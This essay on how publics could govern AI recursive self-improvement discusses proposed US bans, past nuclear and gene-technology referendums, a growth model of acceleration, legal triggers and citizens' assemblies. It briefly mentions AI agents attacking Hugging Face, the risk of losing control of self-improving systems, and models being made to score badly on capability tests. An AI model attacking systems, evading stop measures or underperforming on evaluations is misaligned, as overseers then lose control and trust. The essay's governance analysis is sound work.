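A weaker complaint is that the bill punishes companies for what a system could do, before it has done any harm. Governments also forbid people to keep weapons-grade plutonium at home, without waiting for somebody to misuse it. A law that applies only after the harm is useless if the harm can't be undone.

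The sponsors of the proposed US ban on artificial superintelligence also want the United States to seek international agreements against it, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. But a domestic ban that took effect before those agreements would stop American developers and leave Chinese ones free to continue. The ban would also delay any cures that the banned systems would have helped find.

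### Casar's narrower ban

Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on November 6, the day after METR published its estimate of acceleration at Anthropic. Reason reports that in a podcast interview released five days later, he called a "skinny bill" on the subject a priority for the new Congress and said Republicans might support it. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Act he had introduced with Sanders, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it.

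A narrower bill would deal directly with the process that worries Casar, and it could leave chatbots, medical software and most uses of existing models alone. But its effect would depend on how much automation it allowed.

A law that banned only full recursive self-improvement, in which people do none of the work, would allow a company to comply by keeping a few people involved. If people did 5% of the original work at their old speed and AI did the rest almost instantly, research could go up to 20 times as fast (1/0.05). Most of the acceleration that the public might want to prevent would still be legal. A law that banned all automated AI research would also ban an engineer from asking a model to fix a line of code, and would ban the use of AI agents to study how to make AI safer.

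Enforcement would also be difficult because an inspector would have to work out who did the thinking behind an experiment. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be easier to check, because an auditor would only need to know when a company finished training a model and when it began using that model for research. The company and the auditor could still dispute whether the model was "significantly" more capable.

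### Europe's law and Britain's promise

The European Union shows that legislators can regulate powerful models, though slowly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations, and those rules began to apply only in August 2025. Voters had little direct influence. If a million EU citizens sign a petition for a new law, the Commission must respond but does not have to propose one.

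In Britain, the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won a large majority that July, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill to carry out the promise. Voters had no way to make the government act, and few were likely to change their vote over the delay.

### When voters decided about a technology

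A referendum avoids this problem by putting one issue to the whole electorate. Several countries have held referendums on nuclear power or gene technology, and experts disagreed about the risks of both.

| Vote | What voters had to decide | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Whether a law allowing the Zwentendorf nuclear plant to start up should take effect | 64% | 50.5% no |
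| Sweden, March 1980 | Which of three plans for phasing out nuclear power to adopt | 76% | Option 1: 18.9%; option 2: 39.1%; option 3: 38.7%; blank: 3.3% |
| Switzerland, June 1998 | Whether to ban genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms and related patents | 41% | 67% no |
| Switzerland, November 2005 | Whether to keep genetically modified crops and animals out of farming for five years | 42% | 56% yes |
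| Taiwan, August 2025 | Whether to restart the Maanshan nuclear plant once the authorities had confirmed that it was safe | 30% | 74% yes, but too few votes to pass |

Austrian voters had the clearest question to answer, whether to open a finished nuclear plant. But some of them were voting on Chancellor Bruno Kreisky instead. He supported the plant and had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so people who wanted him gone had a reason to vote no whatever they thought about nuclear power. The plant's opponents won by fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and the plant never produced any electricity. Kreisky stayed in office and increased his majority in the May 1979 election.

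Sweden offered more options, but this made the result harder to interpret. All three options promised to end nuclear power eventually, so people who wanted to keep it had none to vote for. The first two shared the same main text and would let the number of reactors rise from six to 12, then close them gradually. The second added public ownership of nuclear plants, which allowed the Social Democrats to campaign separately from the conservatives. Only the third would close the six working reactors within ten years. Supporters of nuclear power could say that 58% had voted for 12 reactors, and opponents could say that almost everyone had voted for a phase-out.

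The referendum was advisory, and parliament then set 2010 as the end date, which had not appeared on any of the ballots. Sweden had closed only two of its 12 reactors by then. In 2010 parliament voted to allow new reactors to replace old ones, and six of the 12 are still running.

### Money and the scope of the question

In Switzerland, citizens who collect 100,000 signatures can force a vote on changing the constitution. One such vote, in 1998, was on a ban that would have ended drug companies' research on genetically modified mice. The companies campaigned hard against it, and scientists marched through the streets. The companies and their allies far outspent the ban's supporters, but nobody knows by how much because Swiss law did not then require campaigns to publish their spending.

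Industry spending may not have decided the result, because the 2005 proposal differed in ways that could explain much of its success. It covered farming but not medical research. It also lasted only five years, so voters who were unsure about the risks could support it without making a permanent decision. Casar's narrower ban might therefore do better with the public than a permanent ban on everything that could lead to superintelligence, particularly if it had an end date.

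But the end date may mean less than voters expect. The Swiss parliament has repeatedly extended the five-year moratorium, which has now lasted more than 20 years. Opponents of a temporary pause in AI research could fairly cite this, though supporters could answer that elected politicians chose each extension and that the public could have forced another vote.

### Turnout rules

Most people who voted in Taiwan's referendum wanted to restart the plant, but Taiwanese law requires at least a quarter of eligible voters to vote yes. About 4.3 million did, fewer than the 5 million needed. With a turnout of 30%, roughly 85% of those who voted would have had to support the proposal for it to pass.

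Such rules can decide whether a referendum passes. The Swiss moratorium won 56% of the vote on a turnout of 42%, so about 23% of the electorate supported it, too few to pass under Taiwan's rule. A vote as lopsided as Taiwan's would almost certainly have passed in Switzerland, which requires a majority of voters and of cantons but no minimum turnout.

Requiring a minimum number of yes votes in a referendum stops a small, motivated group from changing the law when few others vote. It also favors the outcome that follows if the proposal fails, which for AI self-improvement would usually mean letting companies continue. A legislature could remove this advantage by asking voters to choose between a limit and no limit, with neither as the default.

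Even a valid referendum result does not force a government to change course. In 2018, Taiwanese voters repealed a legal deadline for closing all nuclear plants by 2025. The government removed the deadline from the law but carried on with the closures, and the last reactor shut down in May 2025. The referendum three months later failed, but that November the economics ministry approved an assessment that found a restart of Maanshan feasible.

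### Accidents before a vote

Sweden held its referendum because of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. The Social Democrats had resisted a vote on nuclear power but changed their minds within days of the accident. Austrians had voted on a nuclear plant less than five months earlier. Given how close their result was, they might have rejected the plant by a much wider margin if they had voted after the accident.

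Italy voted on nuclear power in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima disaster began, and about 94% of voters rejected the government's plans for new plants. People are right to treat an accident as evidence. But the reactors planned for Italy were no more dangerous in June than in February, and a public that had considered the possibility of a major accident in February should not have changed its mind completely.

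An incident like the agents' attack on Hugging Face could have the same effect on a vote about AI. Good news could also mislead voters. A model's discovery of a cancer treatment in the month before the vote would not make the next generation of models easier to control. Fixing the date well in advance would at least stop a government or a campaign from choosing a moment when the news suited it.

### Votes that a later public can change

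Later electorates could reverse all these decisions, though some reversals would be expensive. Austria could still build a nuclear plant if it amended its constitution, which has prohibited them since 1999. Sweden reversed its phase-out, and Switzerland can let its moratorium lapse.

Voters could later reverse a limit on self-improvement, though too late for patients who died waiting for new treatments. They might not be able to reverse a vote to allow full recursive self-improvement if people then lost control of the systems. This is a good reason to require more than a bare majority to allow it, such as 60% of the vote or majorities in two referendums a year apart. People who would benefit from faster progress could object that their votes would count for less. The objection has some merit, but many constitutions already require larger majorities for decisions that are hard to undo.

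### Writing a question about self-improvement

The United States has never held a national referendum, and its constitution does not provide for one. But Californians can propose and pass state laws, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. A measure there might ask:

> Should it be illegal for a company in California to let AI systems do more than half the work of developing a more capable AI system until an independent agency has confirmed that people can monitor and stop that work?

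Most voters could probably follow this sentence, and it avoids the term "recursive self-improvement". A judge would have more trouble with it.

Whether AI does "more than half of the work" depends on how the law measures work. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, so the company would already be breaking the law if it counted lines of merged code. But in August AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with no more than high-level human supervision. If the law used that measure, the company could nearly double its use of automated research and still comply. Both figures come from Anthropic, which would have a strong incentive to prefer the second measure.

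Regulators would need a test to decide whether a model is "more capable", and a company could deliberately score badly on it or improve the model in ways it did not cover. Because the measure would apply only to research "in California", companies might be tempted to move their research to another state. Congress could also override the measure.

OpenAI could argue that it already meets the strict-sounding requirement to "monitor and stop", because it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This ability is of little use if nobody notices a reason to give the order. The agency would have to decide how good the monitoring must be, which is much of what voters may have thought they were deciding. Taiwan's question similarly left the authorities to judge safety.

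The ballot would also have to explain what happens if the measure fails. Someone who opposes AI development might vote no because she distrusts the agency, not realising that a no vote would let companies continue without the limit. A single yes-or-no question also cannot distinguish people who want a ban from those who prefer pacing or disclosure. If both groups voted no because the measure was too weak for one and too strict for the other, companies would face no new limit, even though most voters wanted one.

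The Ohio towns that banned data centres over 25 megawatts had an easier task, because an inspector can measure how much power a building uses. No comparable meter exists for the share of research that AI does. A shorter question could leave the measurement out:

> Should companies need permission from a public agency before AI systems take over most AI research?

This version asks mainly for a value judgement about whether the developers or the public should have the last word. It would be easier to understand and would not go out of date as quickly. But it would give the agency, or the legislators who write its rules, much more power to decide what the vote means. Sweden's parliament had the same freedom when it chose 2010.

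The full text of the law could reduce that freedom by requiring developers to keep logs of what AI does and admit inspectors, setting penalties, and fixing a date for a second vote. But few voters would read it. Before the campaign began, officials could show the ballot question to a random sample of people and ask which of several practices it would forbid, such as an engineer using a coding assistant or a model choosing its own experiments. If most people answered incorrectly, officials could rewrite the question.

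## Whether public decisions can keep pace

Voters could answer a well-written question and still be too late. Panels, laws and referendums take months or years, and AI may change a great deal in the meantime. How much it changes depends on whether research speeds up or slows down as AI does more of it. Economists study this with a model simple enough to work through by hand.

### How fast the doublings could come

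Let *S* be the capability of AI software and *R* the total research that has gone into it so far. Suppose that

*S* = *R*ʳ

*r* measures the returns to research effort. If *r* is 2, doubling total research makes the software four times as capable. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that the rate of research is proportional to the software's capability, *S*.

To double *S*, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But the software doing the research is now twice as capable, so the work goes twice as fast. Each doubling then takes

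2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. If *r* is above 1, the doublings get shorter. If it is below 1, they get longer.

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the fifth takes 12 × 2^(4/*r* − 4) months. That is 3 months if *r* is 2, and about 39 months if *r* is 0.7.

| *r* | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 39 months | 9.9 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 5 years |
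| 1.07 | 10 months | 4.6 years |
| 1.9 | 3.2 months | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 3 months | 2.8 years |

The fast and slow cases look alike at first. After two years, software is 5.8 times as capable as at the start in the fast case (*r* = 2) and 3.4 times as capable in the slow case (*r* = 0.7). After three years, it is 68 times as capable in the fast case and 5 times as capable in the slow case. A government that waited until it was sure which case it was in could lose most of the time it had left to act.

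The estimates that Chan and colleagues cite, between 1.2 and 1.9, point to acceleration. A newer estimate is closer to the dividing line. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes efficiency, or how much research a given amount of computing power yields on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Self-sustaining acceleration needs both, because people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks if only efficiency improves, and the same chips have to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves.

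Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52 for the latter. In the simple model, the fifth doubling would take about 30 years at the low end of that range and just over two months at the high end. Progress accelerated in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against treating this as a probability. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all his other inputs combined. AI companies probably have much better data on that rate than anyone else.

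### What the model leaves out

In the model, computing power for experiments never runs short as software improves. In practice, a million automated researchers might have to wait for the same machines. Suppose that doubling *S* multiplies the speed of research by only √2. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2. None of the central estimates Chan and colleagues cite is that high.

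Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this limit with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one of their two models, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computing power, but they hardly can in the other, which assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models.

Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Models can partly make up for the shortage by learning from their own attempts at problems with checkable answers, but this is harder in a subject like biology, where checking an answer may require a slow experiment.

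The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that progress can race towards infinity, as it does in the simple model when *r* is above 1, only if the time each round of the loop takes shrinks towards zero. If every round included a three-month training run, there could be at most four rounds a year, though each could still bring a bigger jump than the last. The public would then face a limited number of decisions, but more could depend on each one.

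None of these limits is certain to apply soon. In a July note on the economics of self-improvement, researchers at METR (2026) found less than overwhelming evidence for each possible bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's later study of Anthropic found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

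### How long panels, laws and votes take

| Public decision | Time taken |
|---|---|
| South Korea's deliberative poll on two reactors | About 3 months |
| A typical citizens' panel, including preparation | 3 to 4 months or more |
| Cambridge's review of gene-splicing research | 7 months |
| Sweden's nuclear referendum, counted from the Three Mile Island accident | 12 months |
| California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | About 12 months |
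| The European Union's rules for general-purpose models, from the first proposal of the AI Act | 52 months |

If the first doubling takes 12 months and *r* is 0.7, everything in the table except the European law fits within one doubling. If *r* is 2 instead, a panel as quick as South Korea's takes as long as the fifth doubling, and the European law arrives a year and a half after that doubling ends.

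Twelve months may be too slow a starting pace. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software alone doubles the efficiency of training every four and a half months. At that starting pace, five doublings at *r* = 2 would take just over a year. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) supposes that the first doubling after full automation takes only a month. On that assumption, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year even at *r* = 0.7, where each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. A legislature could therefore fall far behind even if progress were slowing.

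Some public decisions also have fixed dates. Californians normally vote on citizens' initiatives only at November general elections in even-numbered years. A measure on self-improvement would have to wait until November 2028 unless the state held a special election.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that technology can speed up while human thought and official calendars do not. They imagine the last century's events squeezed into a decade, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier than the one reached. In 2020, an American advisory committee met to consider the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly in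 part because the law requires 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

However, a public only needs to settle a few large questions, such as whether AI may take over most research and who can stop it, rather than vote again at every doubling. In practice, it is difficult to choose when to ask these questions.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could easily change its course but do not know what its effects will be. Later they know the effects, but so much depends on the technology that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from unpaved roads. By the time people understood what cars did to cities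 and the air, they had built their lives around driving.

The European Union acted too early with its AI Act, which the Commission proposed before ChatGPT existed. The disadvantage of acting late is also becoming visible, because Anthropic's new shareholders own part of a company whose plans depend on automating its research.

Self-improvement could worsen the dilemma in two ways. The interval between "too early" and "too late" lasted decades for cars but could last months in the fast version of the model. A late correction might also be impossible, whereas cities can still remove cars at some expense.

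Still, knowledge and control both change gradually, so there may be a period when people have enough of each. The end of 2026 could be such a period. METR has incomplete evidence of acceleration, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently shown that they can delay some of their work.

Collingridge advised people to choose options that are quick and cheap to correct if they turn out to be wrong. He did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. By his standard, a waiting period between models is a good early measure because a government can cancel it in a day. Permission for full recursive self-improvement is a bad early measure because it would be hard to reverse.

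### Rules with triggers

Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion would move too fast for ordinary policymaking, so they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. One option is a limit on how far capabilities may rise within a given period. Another is a plan, agreed with data centre operators, for pausing particular research workloads.

American stock exchanges already use rules of this kind. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The rules stopped trading four times in March 2020 without anyone having to vote during the panic. The public could likewise take its time to agree on rules for AI in advance, so that a fast response would not have to wait for a public decision.

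But unlike a share index, the pace of research inside an AI company is hidden from almost everyone. Suppose a law required a pause once AI progress had doubled in speed. METR's benchmark calculation for Anthropic gave a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so lawyers could dispute whether the threshold had been met. A better law would specify how to treat the uncertainty. It might require fuller disclosure once the central estimate passed 1.5, and a pause once the whole interval lay above 2. METR's figures would now trigger the disclosure requirement but not the pause.

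Legal triggers also go out of date. If training efficiency doubled five times, a company could match a model trained at SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations using about 3 × 10²⁴, and so avoid the law's main duties. Forethought warns that if software improved rapidly, rules based on computing power would soon stop constraining the leading developers.

Unlike Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which did not oblige the company to slow down, a public trigger would need to name an action as well as a threshold, and specify who must take that action and when it lapses. Someone other than the developer would also need to decide when the threshold had been met.

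### Acting within limits the public has set

No trigger can anticipate every emergency, so someone must have discretion. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) leaves decisions during an emergency to experts and officials. A citizens' assembly would decide how much risk a society will accept, set limits on emergency action in advance, and judge afterwards whether officials had stayed within them.

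Britain runs its monetary policy in a similar way. The government sets an inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the bank's governor has to explain why in an open letter. An AI agency could likewise choose how long a company must wait before using a new model for research, while elected politicians or an assembly set the maximum risk allowed. The comparison is limited because nobody can calculate the risk of losing control of AI the way statisticians calculate inflation.

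The agency would also need some independence. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, points out that the American government's AI testing centre has changed its name twice and is still part of the Commerce Department. A president who didn't want a slowdown could tell such an agency not to order one.

A standing panel could keep the public involved without months of preparation each time. Belgium's German-speaking community has had one since 2019. A council of 24 citizens, chosen by lottery, picks subjects for larger temporary panels and follows up on their recommendations, and politicians have to respond to them. For the United States, Frazier proposes a council of 100 people serving two-year terms, with three months of training on AI before they start. He would have them select constitutions for AI models, but a trained council could also answer a question about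 the pace of AI development within weeks.

Members of a standing panel would need frequent new briefings, because in the fast version of the model, software becomes nearly six times as capable during a two-year term. Frazier would have experts from government and industry compile the training materials, which would give AI companies influence over what members learned about them. Lobbyists would also have two years to get to know the members, while a temporary panel meets for only a few weekends.

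Review after the fact works best if emergency orders expire. An agency might stop a project for 60 days, after which the order would lapse unless a legislature or panel confirmed it. The United States has tried this with war. A 1973 law requires the president to withdraw forces from hostilities after about 60 days unless Congress approves, but in 2011 the Obama administration continued bombing Libya by arguing that the operation did not count as "hostilities". An AI law could define its terms more tightly. Even so, a review can only deter future mistakes and end reversible ones, so it would not protect against an irreversible mistake made in the first 60 days.

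### Using a slowdown to deliberate

The remaining approach is to slow the research down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing the research to gain time, which they said the world currently lacks, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

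In the simple model, extra time is most valuable in the later doublings. Suppose *r* is 2 and the law adds a three-month wait to each doubling, about the upper end of the waiting period that Amodei proposes. The first doubling then takes 15 months instead of 12, which makes little difference. The fifth takes six months instead of three, which is long enough for a citizens' panel to meet and report before the next doubling. All five take 49 months instead of 34. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that research stops during the wait. Lifland, whose model lets other research continue, found a delay of only about two months before full automation.

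A fixed wait also falls behind if progress keeps accelerating. Forethought mentions that policy could be used to keep capabilities growing at a steady rate. In this example, holding every doubling to 12 months would require a nine-month wait by the fifth doubling. Companies would resist that far more than a 90-day wait, and patients who needed new medicines would have a serious complaint too.

A government that delays AI also has to use the time. If it slowed AI for a year without calling a panel, drafting a law or setting a date for a vote, the public would be no closer to a decision at the end. The simplest remedy is to require the deliberation in the same law that imposes the delay.

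### Landemore's three tiers

Hélène Landemore, the political theorist who argued that diverse groups can outperform experts, has changed her plans to suit a shorter timetable. In Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*, she and her co-authors made an early case for giving randomly chosen citizens a role in governing AI. She would still prefer a long, in-person process in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. In August 2026, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, wrote that there might not be time for that and proposed a consultation with three tiers:

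- In the first, AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from AI and what it should never do. Models turn the answers into a draft constitution within months.
- In the second, people discuss the draft with one another online, with AI moderators, and correct it.
- In the third, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, send their results to a global assembly, which can approve, amend or replace the earlier texts.

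The first tier leaves the world with at least a first draft if time runs out. Otherwise, the slower tiers take over. The first tier could be quick. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June, and in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week.

The heads of AI companies would convene the first tier, because Landemore thinks no government has the reach to do it. She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly and governments to fund the national ones. The constitution would not be enforceable in court. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades as governments and campaigners invoked it. That comparison undermines the case for urgency, since influence that takes decades to grow would arrive long after the events it was meant to affect.

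Landemore expects countries that refuse to take part to face consequences, which might include losing access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips and computing power. This could persuade a small country that imports its chips to join, but it is much less likely to persuade the United States, whose companies design the best chips, or China, which is building its own industry. She concedes that many countries that signed the declaration violate it daily.

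She also acknowledges that the first tier has weaknesses, since chatbot users do not represent humanity and models tend to flatten moral differences between cultures. She replies that the first democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. But those generations had time, and a model's first draft could shape everything that follows because people start from it. Her questions also concern what AI is for, so someone could answer all of them without saying how fast it should improve.

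### An assembly as a witness

A month later, Landemore and Audrey Tang addressed the pace itself. When Amodei called for pacing on September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but the race continued. Landemore and Tang explain this with the stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. They would all rather have the stag, but a hunter will settle for a hare if he expects the others to leave.

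Suppose that pacing together is worth 10 to a company, racing is worth 6 whatever its rivals do, and pacing alone is worth nothing. If *p* is the chance that its rivals will all pace, the company does better by pacing when

10 × *p* > 6

so it needs to be more than 60% confident in them. If it has five rivals, each independently 90% likely to keep its word, the chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The company races, although everyone would rather have paced.

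All sides need reassurance, which Landemore and Tang think requires verification and a witness everyone believes. Embedded evaluators could do much of the verification, but because the laboratories bring them in, an independent global assembly would serve as the witness.

To be independent, the assembly would have to be convened by a body such as the United Nations or a coalition of foundations and smaller countries, rather than by the companies or the two leading governments. It would have no power to bind a state and could only tell each side what the other was doing and say publicly whether the terms were fair. Its members would depend on technical inspectors to check data centres. Members living in China might also find it hard to contradict their government, and the US government would be aware of this.

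The argument depends most on the payoffs. If a company or country expected to gain 12 by racing while the others paced, but only 10 by pacing with them, it would race even if it were certain that the others would keep their word. A witness does not solve this prisoner's dilemma, though a credible threat might. President Trump has described AI as this kind of race. He told reporters in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. Landemore and Tang believe that a lead gained by racing could ruin everyone, including the leader. If they are right and governments believe it too, the game is a stag hunt. Evidence about the danger may therefore do more for a slowdown than a new witness would.

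### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

The Citizens' Track on AI, the campaign to bring citizen deliberation into international talks, is more modest than either proposal but further along. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, is its interim secretariat, and its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. Local groups would convene most of its assemblies. The campaign launched its white paper around events in Geneva in July 2026, sent recommendations for the next round of UN talks, and in September began designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold an assembly.

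The talks are the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025. Governments use it to exchange views and do not negotiate binding rules there. Even if the campaign got everything it wanted, citizens would only be advising a meeting whose own conclusions are advisory. The American government has also rejected governance of AI by international bodies and could ignore the results with few consequences. China has been more open to a UN role, but that does not commit it to letting citizens' assemblies influence its own laboratories.

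The 2021 global assembly on the climate crisis suggests what to expect from one on AI. Organisers chose 100 people by lottery from around the world to discuss the crisis online, and presented their declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. People with different languages and very different incomes were able to deliberate together, but the assembly had little visible effect on the negotiations. A panel of 100 that reflected the world's population would also include only about four Americans, which would make it easy for an American president to dismiss.

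The campaign could still be useful. People in Kenya or Bangladesh have no vote in the countries that build frontier AI, and community assemblies would give them a place to form a view and a way to express it. They would also be better prepared if their governments ever gained a seat in negotiations about the pace of AI development.

### Rivalry with China

All these proposals face the objection that deliberation takes time and China may not wait. Trump, who resists a slowdown for this reason, allowed for some guardrails in September. But Kornbluh reports that Trump later said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

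The objection is strong against stopping alone, because a public that voted for safety could end up less safe if a less careful developer took the lead. It is much weaker against preparing, since the United States could set up a standing panel, agree on triggers or require reports on automated research without slowing any laboratory. It could also adopt stricter limits that took effect only when inspectors confirmed that China had accepted the same ones, and that lapsed if China broke them. Voters could approve these terms before any negotiation began. An American president could then offer a pause that the country had already accepted, which would be worth more to China than one the next president might drop.

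The difficulty is verification, because if nobody can detect a hidden training run, a conditional limit either never starts or never lapses when it should. *Pacing the Frontier* therefore calls for work on technical tools for verification. One signatory added that pacing had to be international and could make things worse if done badly.

### Approval for decisions already made

A quick consultation may also help the companies justify what they were going to do anyway. An executive could say that a million people had taken part, even if none of their answers affected the training schedule. In essays on digital participation in the United States and Singapore, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online platforms can produce plenty of engagement without any real influence. The essays appear in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*.

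Landemore's own examples support this. Anthropic experimented with a public constitution in 2023, but a small team wrote the new constitution it published in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and from Claude. In her view, OpenAI never followed up its Democratic Inputs programme at anything like the scale it could have. She concludes that the companies should finish what they started, though one could equally conclude that they should not be the ones to convene the public.

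A related weakness of panels chosen by lottery is that they disband. An essay on AI and democratic publics for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that researchers pay too much attention to lotteries and deliberation and too little to publics that last. A union, a church or a political party still exists a year later and can punish a politician who ignored it. In that respect, the Ohio residents who organised against data centres had an advantage over the 40 members of the Swiss assembly on AI, although the assembly had studied the subject more broadly.

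Organisers can make empty consultation harder. They can publish beforehand what would follow from each possible answer, including one the sponsor would dislike. They can also insist that the decision stay open until the public has answered, as it did in Cambridge and South Korea. An AI company could do the same by not using its next model for research for three months while a panel decided on what terms to proceed.
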